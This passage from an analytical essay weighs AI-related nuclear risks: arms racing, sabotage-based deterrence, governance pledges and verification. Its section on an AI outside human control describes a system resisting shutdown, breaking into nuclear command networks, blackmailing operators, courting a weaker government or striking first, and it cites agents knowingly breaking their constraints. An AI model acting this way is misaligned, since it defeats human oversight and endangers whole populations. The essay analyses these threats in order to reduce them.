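They then change two of the scores, while warning that only their order matters. If both sides race, each side's score drops to 1 because the race raises the risk of several catastrophes, including preventive war, misuse of AI and loss of control. If only one side races, its score drops from 4 to 3 because it may not gain dominance.

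Even with the new numbers, racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 points whether it races or not, but if the rival races, the state gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. To defeat the case for racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their claims that cooperation has its own benefits and that restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely. If mutual restraint were worth 4 points, for example, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more likely than not to hold back too.

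Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers for a country that races: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. They see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could start one.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure about preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. However, the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. In their view, an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and quickly designing better versions of itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A conflict over Taiwan seems more likely to lead to nuclear war than a preventive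 attack, because China and the United States already have other reasons to fight over the island.

Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter a great deal. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that could push a state towards such an attack. The newsletter Import AI summed up RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This makes advising governments awkward, because leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy have no reason to attack anyone over it, but also no reason to guard against losing control of it.

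### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the temptation to attack into deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM they would threaten to stop a project before it succeeds.

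Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the main activity to deter is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They recommend that states tell each other what would provoke sabotage and how far they would go, avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that it looks like an escalation, and gradually build ways to inspect each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual sabotage as a possible default outcome that would be stable only if each side can both see the other's projects well enough and disrupt them.

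Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of the criticisms of MAIM. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called its threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for tensions that any race to superintelligence would produce.

Rehman and colleagues also pointed out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined state to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This only partly answers the objection, because if sabotage works nine times out of ten, a state that continues still has a one-in-ten chance of success. It would stop mainly for fear of escalation after the sabotage,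 so the scheme relies on the danger it is meant to contain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that covert sabotage may stop working as AI companies improve their cybersecurity, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was being trained there. Asking states to leave their data centres exposed may not solve this, since they also have to protect them from thieves and terrorists. The target may also have threatened to retaliate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues that states use such threats to deter attacks on essential AI infrastructure. If one state adopted that policy and its rival adopted MAIM, each could see its own next step as defensive.

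Other strategists would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand hostile uses of AI, however fast the technology develops.

### Could AI bring lasting dominance?

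Fearon, whose work on bargaining underlies much of this debate, doubts that a lead in AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed the world because a state can use them to destroy a rival's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. An AI-driven economic boom would not change that. Even with a perfect missile shield, the United States would still have to worry about nuclear bombs being smuggled in like drugs.

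Fearon's main point holds, because to defeat nuclear deterrence AI would have to stop smuggled bombs as well as submarines and mobile launchers. Smuggled bombs would still be a dangerous substitute for missiles, since someone could steal them or set one off by accident. Fearon accepts that if AGI weakened existing deterrents, the arms race to restore them would carry its own risks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing to build advanced AI, thinks superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A LawAI commentary expresses uncertainty about this. The physics of finding submarines gives some reason to doubt it, and Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production lines and an armed force that knows how to use the weapon.

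The leading state would also need a very large lead. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether any state could get one, because American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require being fifteen generations of AI ahead rather than one, and that rivals could close the gap by stealing models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI does all the research itself, a lead of a few months could grow too large to overcome. Nobody has seen that happen, so the possibility remains open. Rendall and colleagues also object to Fearon's reasoning, arguing that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable.

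On present evidence, lasting dominance over a state with a large nuclear arsenal looks unlikely, though a frightened government might still believe in it.

### Would a rival see it coming?

Outsiders can easily spot large data centres but can't easily see what happens inside them. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage notes that outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, but find it much harder to learn who controls it, what they use it for, and how good their algorithms are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes poor visibility its main objection to MAIM.

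Timing adds to the difficulty. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of superintelligence, examines in *Refining MAIM* what such threats need in order to deter, including a stage of AI development that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

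Mistaken attacks are as much of a worry as missed warnings. Suppose that one in 20 of a rival's large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. As with missile alarms, most warnings would be false, and if a government bombed every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

### Would force stop it?

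Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that AI projects were physically vulnerable in 2025. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Armed forces already treat data centres as targets. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

However, the knowledge needed to build advanced AI would survive an attack on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites to make huge data centres less necessary over time. An attack would therefore delay the project. If Weakville's attack had only an even chance of stopping the AI project for good, its threshold for attacking a non-nuclear Strongland would rise from 8 to 17 per cent, and attacking a nuclear-armed one would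 never be worthwhile.

A delay is worth more if states use it to reach an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would permit narrowly targeted airstrikes after diplomacy has failed. But a nuclear-armed state might not believe that strikes against it were limited, especially if they hit a data centre that also served its armed forces.

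Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. The low end seems more plausible for an open attack on a nuclear power, because leaders would have to be confident about dominance, timing and the effects of force at once. Covert sabotage requires much less confidence and is far more likely. The nuclear risk from sabotage depends on whether the victim discovers it during another crisis.

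### An AI outside human control

Nuclear use could also follow if an AI escaped human control, even if no state wanted to dominate another. A very capable system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, and resist being shut down because that would prevent it from achieving them. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

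Such a system might break into a nuclear command network. Fearon proposes disconnecting these networks completely from outside ones. He has no solution for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case. The researcher Lukas Gloor has suggested that the AI could also offer its code to a weaker government, along with a promise of world domination. Or the AI could attack first because it expected humans to shut it down, while humans reasoned the same way about the AI.

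Specialists differ on how plausible this is, and their estimates mostly concern loss of control in general. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Several more steps would have to follow before a nuclear explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step from an initial failure to catastrophe needs its own evidence, and notes that many scenarios depend on abilities nobody has demonstrated. It gives no overall probability. An AI that still needed power stations and chip factories would also have a good reason to avoid nuclear war.

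Human reactions may be the more likely cause. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a country's allies would have reason to fear an AI project slipping out of control. A nuclear-armed rival might bomb the data centres, and the country that owned them might mistake this for the start of a larger attack.

This case differs helpfully from a bid for dominance because no government wants to lose control of its own AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing AI safety research for the same reason. A state that detected a runaway AI abroad could likewise warn the other government before considering force. The other government would have to believe the warning was not a trick to make it switch off its best system.

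## Governance as the first priority

A government's warning about a runaway AI in another country would be easier to believe if the two countries had already agreed how to send such warnings and what each would do next. Such agreements are rare for the dangers that AI adds to nuclear forces. States have not settled which parts of a nuclear command system should stay free of AI, whether software may pick targets close to nuclear bases, or how to treat an intrusion into a network that carries both nuclear and conventional messages. People who put governance first think the other dangers persist largely because of these gaps.

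In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that fear of being left behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces or to adopt launch on warning. Its rivals then have the same fear and incentive. A common limit would let each state hold back without worrying that it was the only one. One rule can also reduce several dangers. If nuclear-armed states kept out of each other's command networks, they would have fewer scares over discovered malware and less reason to doubt that they could retaliate.

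A lack of rules causes deaths only if one of the other dangers leads to war, so the case for governance depends on how far the rules that states might accept could reduce those dangers.

### Who has promised what

The best-known promise dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes their governments' affirmation that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise covers only that decision and does not mention missile warning, intelligence analysis or the preparation of strike options.

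France and Britain have promised more. The same resolution quotes their policy of keeping human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" could cover the officer who assesses a missile alarm, although each government decides for itself which actions are critical. The United States had joined them in using this wording in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

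Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section contains no penalties, and it addresses how officers carry out a decision rather than how the president reaches it.

Resolution 80/23 cites no similar declaration by Russia, India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet published such a policy to do so.

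### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the resolution, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, so it would cover early-warning work like Petrov's as well as the president's decision to launch.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. According to a commentary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan complained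 that it left out dangers beyond the command system and overlooked differences in how states run their forces and what they disclose.

None of these reasons is an argument for letting a machine launch weapons. Pakistan's complaint has some merit, since AI in conventional war may be the more likely route to a nuclear crisis. The Western objection is weaker because the resolution does not ban AI from command systems. Although it mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament, a state could comply and still use narrow AI tools that check sensors, which could make false alarms rarer.

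The United States has become more hostile to international rules of this kind. In 2024 it supported a broader resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it opposed a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States explained its vote by saying the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology".

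Other forums did no better in 2026. The five-yearly NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles. In November, Mexico's foreign minister said the country was still promoting its initiative (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). On 4 December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the meeting (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

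### Trump and Xi in 2026

Talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, produced more than the UN did, but little specific to nuclear weapons. Shortly before Xi visited the White House in September 2026, Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, urged the two presidents to open high-level talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a more general result, a channel for discussing AI safety. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the meeting, the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

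Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as also saying that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

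This understanding is wider than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional war. It is also looser, because a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and two governments could disagree about which actions are "major". Bessent spoke of "SI" (superintelligence), the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI, so it is unclear whether an ordinary program that classifies radar tracks would count. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

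The 2026 talks preserved the principle of human control under a new American president but added no public detail about nuclear command. The table compares the scope of the main texts.

| Text | Does it cover the launch decision? | Does it cover warning and advice? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and British policy | Yes | Yes, where "critical" | Political promise |
| China and the United States, 2024 | Yes | No | Political promise |
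| Section 1638 | Covers carrying it out | Not mentioned | Policy statement in US law |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not binding; no nuclear-armed state in favour |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Yes, as a "major" action | Unclear | Described by a US minister |

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Kimball considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary because it at least forbids governments from handing the launch decision to a machine. But the principle does not cover what reaches the human beforehand, so it does not address distorted information, narrow menus of options or automation bias.

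This gap already matters in practice. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was referring to the analysis of large streams of data, which a promise about the launch decision would not restrict.

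Kimball also complains that states have no agreed definitions, no rules of conduct and no way to hold each other to account, and that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks about how each would put the principle into practice.

Su and colleagues found that states have not made clear whether "human control" means a human "in the loop", who has to approve an action before a system takes it, or a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can stop it. If an officer on the loop had only three minutes to decide, hesitating could have the same effect as consenting. The term "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) is also ambiguous. In China, it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American term covers infrastructure for everything from monitoring to managing the forces. If both countries agreed to limit AI in NC3,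 they might be limiting different things.

A definition could still be inadequate, because a human can be present without affecting the decision. Exercises might better show whether the human makes a difference. Suppose trainers include 20 false alarms in a series of drills, and one crew rejects 18 of them while another rejects two. Both crews have a human in the loop, but only the first provides a real check. A government could set a minimum score for its own crews without disclosing how its software works.

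### Rules with more content

Su and colleagues want states to define what human oversight requires in each nuclear-related function, and to identify which features of AI systems those states find destabilising. A rule for monitoring might require officers to see each sensor's result before any combined score. A rule for planning might require every set of options to include waiting, and a rule for sending orders might forbid software from starting a transmission. Rules this specific would be easier to follow than a general promise of "meaningful" control, but governments would have to discuss procedures they normally keep secret.

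Kimball also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers built into command software that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might stop a targeting program from nominating any site on a list of nuclear bases and command posts unless a senior officer approved. This would help if an attacker knew a site was nuclear but its software nominated the site too fast for anyone to notice, but not if the list was wrong. In the earlier invented example, software labelled ten nuclear sites as conventional during a four-week war, and a firebreak that relied on the same labels would let all ten strikes through. The defender could prevent this by revealing which sites are nuclear, but that would also help an enemy planning a disarming strike.

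#### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state examines how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The US Congress ordered one in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for a new generation of comprehensive, independent and periodic fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

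AI undermines three assumptions behind older reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. AI is also spread across many systems, so inspectors can't examine it in one piece of hardware. A useful review might therefore start with the president's briefing and work backwards through every program that shaped it, including those in intelligence offices far from the nuclear forces. A review confined to the command system would have missed the AI-generated report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

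The timing of reviews is another difficulty. Suppose a supplier updates a model every month, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices. Over five years, the chance of at least one such fault would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. A review every five years might not find the fault until long after officers had begun to rely on the system, so reviewers would also need a rule for checking updates as they arrive.

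Qualified reviewers may also be hard to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that AI developers usually know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many of the officials and officers responsible for those forces know just as little about the latest AI. Still, a government can begin a review without a treaty or a rival's consent, which makes this one of the most practical proposals. It is weaker as international governance because a secret review doesn't reassure rivals. Kimball would partly address this by requiring military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and by adding independent audits, though rivals may be unable to check such reports.

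#### More time to decide

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. This would probably reduce nuclear risk more than most rules on AI would, and states could agree on it without first defining AI. The main obstacle is that governments with fixed silos may be unwilling to risk losing them by waiting to retaliate.

Another proposal is for states to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. If they meant it, this would remove the threat of nuclear use by a state losing a conventional war to an opponent with better AI. Russia would find this agreement especially hard to accept, since its doctrine allows nuclear use in response to some conventional attacks.

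#### The Rome declaration

In July 2026, a meeting of more than 200 people at the Vatican's estate in Castel Gandolfo combined many of these ideas. The participants included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). Their statement, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), is better known as the Rome declaration.

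It declares that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls for fail-safe reviews, an end to cyber operations against nuclear command, lower alert levels, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning.

The word "reckless" allows useful applications, such as software that detects faulty sensors. It also leaves a large loophole, because no government will describe its own project as reckless. A treaty would need more specific terms, perhaps a list of forbidden functions or a minimum standard of testing. The declaration also calls for a timetable to eliminate nuclear weapons and for ways to slow the development of advanced AI. Governments that might accept limits on AI in command systems are unlikely to accept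 all of these proposals, although they could adopt some of them.

The declaration does not bind any government. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, considers it a useful starting point. He thinks its practical value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules and whether developers make the relevant systems transparent.

### An unusually good place to agree?

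In November 2026 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project based on the more hopeful view that states may be more likely to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on most other issues involving AI or nuclear weapons.

The argument for putting governance first starts from the poor state of the usual methods for reducing nuclear risk. New START has no successor, the NPT conference failed, and the Cold War model of two superpowers counting each other's weapons may not suit a world with three major nuclear powers. Settling the disputes that could start a war, such as the one over Taiwan, is harder still. But concern about AI has created separate momentum for cooperation and has already brought modest progress outside traditional arms control. The project aims to use that momentum to reduce nuclear risk, with particular attention to what Beijing might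 accept.

It also answers two common objections to making rules for a new technology. The first is that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. Perry World House replies that armed forces absorb technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern systems that remain in flux for years rather than months. The second is that private companies control much of the technology. In the project's view, this can help, because standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public and governments can refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

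The argument from slow absorption is strong for warning systems, which take years to buy and approve, but much weaker for staff work. An analyst can start using a new language model as soon as it appears on an office computer, and an agreement about nuclear command would not normally apply to that analyst. Public standards have a similar limit. A test of how often a model invents facts would be useful to a nuclear planner, but it would not show how the model behaves in a simulated missile attack. Perry World House's case is therefore strongest for systems close to the weapons, although much of AI's near-term danger may come from uses further from them.

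The votes on resolution 80/23 are another reason not to be optimistic, since concern about AI was already high when they took place. They are not conclusive, because Russia said it wanted the nuclear-weapon states to talk among themselves first, and the others might prefer a small private negotiation to a public text written by Mexico. Su and colleagues suggest starting with concrete, easily achievable goals and using existing informal forums.

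### Renouncing what nobody wanted

Sceptics reply that states make only promises that require no sacrifice. Singer, for example, argues that Biden and Xi gave up nothing they wanted. Perry World House agrees that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but adds that they have not yet made formal commitments even on that.

RSIS's analysis of the UN vote partly answers the claim that statements about human control have no consequences. The nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution although it could not bind them, and RSIS infers that they wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. But the vote also supports the sceptics. Governments accepted a narrow promise about launching weapons and rejected a broad one about the systems that inform the launch, which suggests that they want to use AI in those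 systems.

A state's promise not to do something it has little reason to do can still be useful if its wishes later change. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when neither superpower had a pressing need to put them there. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and the treaty gave other governments a clear rule to cite. Russia denied the accusation and vetoed a related Security Council resolution, so the treaty has not settled the dispute. Automated launch could likewise become more attractive if warning times shrink or a government comes to trust its software more than its officers. A ban would then be much harder to negotiate than it is now.

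For present risks, though, the sceptics are mostly right about where effort should go. Suppose that machine-made launch decisions account for 1 per cent of AI-related nuclear risk, and misleading warnings and advice for 60 per cent. A promise that eliminated the risk from machine-made launch decisions would cut the total by one percentage point. A rule that removed only a sixth of the risk from misleading warnings and advice would cut it by ten points. Even with a one-in-five chance of adoption, the rule's expected reduction would be two points, twice that of the promise. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds unless machine launch is a far larger danger than most specialists believe.

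The objection is weaker against fail-safe reviews and longer decision times. A government would adopt these because it feared its own mistakes, and it would benefit even if its rivals did nothing. That also means these measures are not evidence that an international agreement has to come first.

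## Verification as the first priority

The case for putting verification first rests on limits that make sense only if both sides accept them. A government can review its own nuclear systems whatever its rivals do, but a navy that stopped using AI to hunt for missile submarines would gain nothing if its rival secretly continued. Governments are unlikely to accept such limits until each can check what the other is doing, so they may have to develop ways of checking before they agree on rules.

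An unverified promise should do little to reassure a rival. Suppose country A sees a 30 per cent chance that country B is secretly building software to track A's submarines, and B then promises not to. A cheat would make the same promise as an honest government, so A's estimate should stay at about 30 per cent. If A then carried out an inspection that would catch four cheats out of five, and found nothing, its estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. If the inspection would catch only one cheat in ten, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 28 per cent.

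The pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions are also unverified. According to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, there would be no simple way to verify such pledges even if every nuclear-armed state made one.

### Missiles and code

In Cold War arms control, a state could usually see the weapons it wanted to limit. Lin recalls that states could use satellites to watch the construction of submarines and missile silos, and to observe missile tests. Where appearance was not enough, physical measurements could help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different warheads, which inspectors could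 tell apart with a neutron detector.

Inspectors have nothing comparable to measure in software. Satellites cannot show what a program does, and Lin argues that even inspectors on site would have to view the code running on the computer. A determined adversary could disguise the purpose of that code fairly easily. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command, or for any other military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable". With machine learning, even an honest state that handed over everything might be unable to prove it was telling the truth. Researchers are trying to translate the inner workings of these systems into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say the methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

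Software can also change much faster than missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that loading extra warheads onto American submarines would take many months, because each boat has to return to port. A warhead count is therefore still roughly right a month later. A state can replace a program in minutes, so an inspection shows only what was running at the time. The program may also run on the computers that carry launch orders, which governments would be very reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine.

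### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely limit their arms because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it. Fear of cheating alone does not explain the rarity of agreements, since an honest state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement.

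They set this out in a formal model. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, a state will keep its promise when

[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which a cheat loses when caught. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Success also ends the deal, because the model assumes the other side learns of new weapons at once.

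With invented values of 10 per cent for s, 20 for R, 100 for G and 2 for k, the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of detection. If faster development raises s to 15 per cent and nothing else changes, it needs about a 59 per cent chance. If any inspections thorough enough to give more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would also expose the inspected state to attack, an agreement is possible in the first case, but no level of inspection works in the second.

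Verifying limits on AI is likely to require intrusive inspections that reveal sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products. They consider warships easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that inspecting a technology reveals more when states have built it into many other systems. For example, inspectors tracing every use of AI behind a president's briefing would learn a great deal about how that country gathers intelligence.

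Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three settings that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. Iraq is probably the best historical argument for putting verification first, because the failure to verify its disarmament contributed to a war. But the case also suggests that a government already expecting deception may not believe a clean inspection.

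The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A method that confirms compliance and reveals nothing else would therefore be very useful.

Secrecy also helps explain why states wait to regulate new technology. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper last revised in May 2026, observes that arms control mostly covers technologies that at least one side already has. States keep their research secret to prevent copying, but this also prevents them from seeing who is ahead. By the time the leader discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted state that expects to lose its lead soon. Canfil supports this argument with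 two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

The United States has some reason to expect that, since Chinese AI is probably only months behind its own. But that estimate comes from commercial models, which anyone can test, and Washington may know very little about the software in China's warning centres. Canfil's argument suggests that neither government will want limits on such software until both have installed it. Perry World House, which cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*, accepts that states want to keep their options open while they adopt a technology, but thinks such obstacles are often overstated.

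### What New START provided

New START came close to a method that confirms compliance and discloses little else. From February 2011 it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

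Random checks like this are powerful because a cheating state cannot know which missile the inspectors will choose. If a state had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). After 20 inspections, the chance would be 88 per cent.

The inspections also made each side's own reports more credible. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* reports that the two sides exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, and a complete set of data every six months that would fill about 100 pages. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, so a false entry risked being exposed at the next one.

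Much of this had stopped well before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023, in protest at American support for Ukraine, and halted its data exchanges, notifications and reports on missile tests. The United States then took similar steps. Its expiry ended the legal limits and any prospect of reviving inspections under the same treaty. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply before the deadline.

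Both countries can now add warheads to missiles they already have. The Federation estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its silo-based missiles from 400 to a maximum of 800, and could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. With bombers included, both deployed arsenals could nearly double, although the Federation thinks a full build-up highly unlikely. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has but not how many warheads each missile carries, so each side has more reason to plan for the worst. A state that fears for its weapons may then rely more on launch on warning.

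Diplomacy has not replaced what the treaty provided. On the day it expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported no active negotiations. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the declaration gave no time frame and contained no arms-control commitments.

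The Federation considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory in the near future. Governments that will not let inspectors count covered warheads are unlikely to let them examine command software, so checks on AI will probably have to work without such visits.

### Ways to check an AI commitment

The easiest method is a declaration, in which a state lists the nuclear functions where it uses AI and the limits it has set. Rivals can compare the declaration with later evidence, and a lie would damage the state if a defector or a leak exposed it. But rivals learn nothing from it about uses the state leaves out, whether deliberately or because it defines them differently. New START's declarations were valuable because inspectors could check them, and no one can yet check declarations about AI that way.

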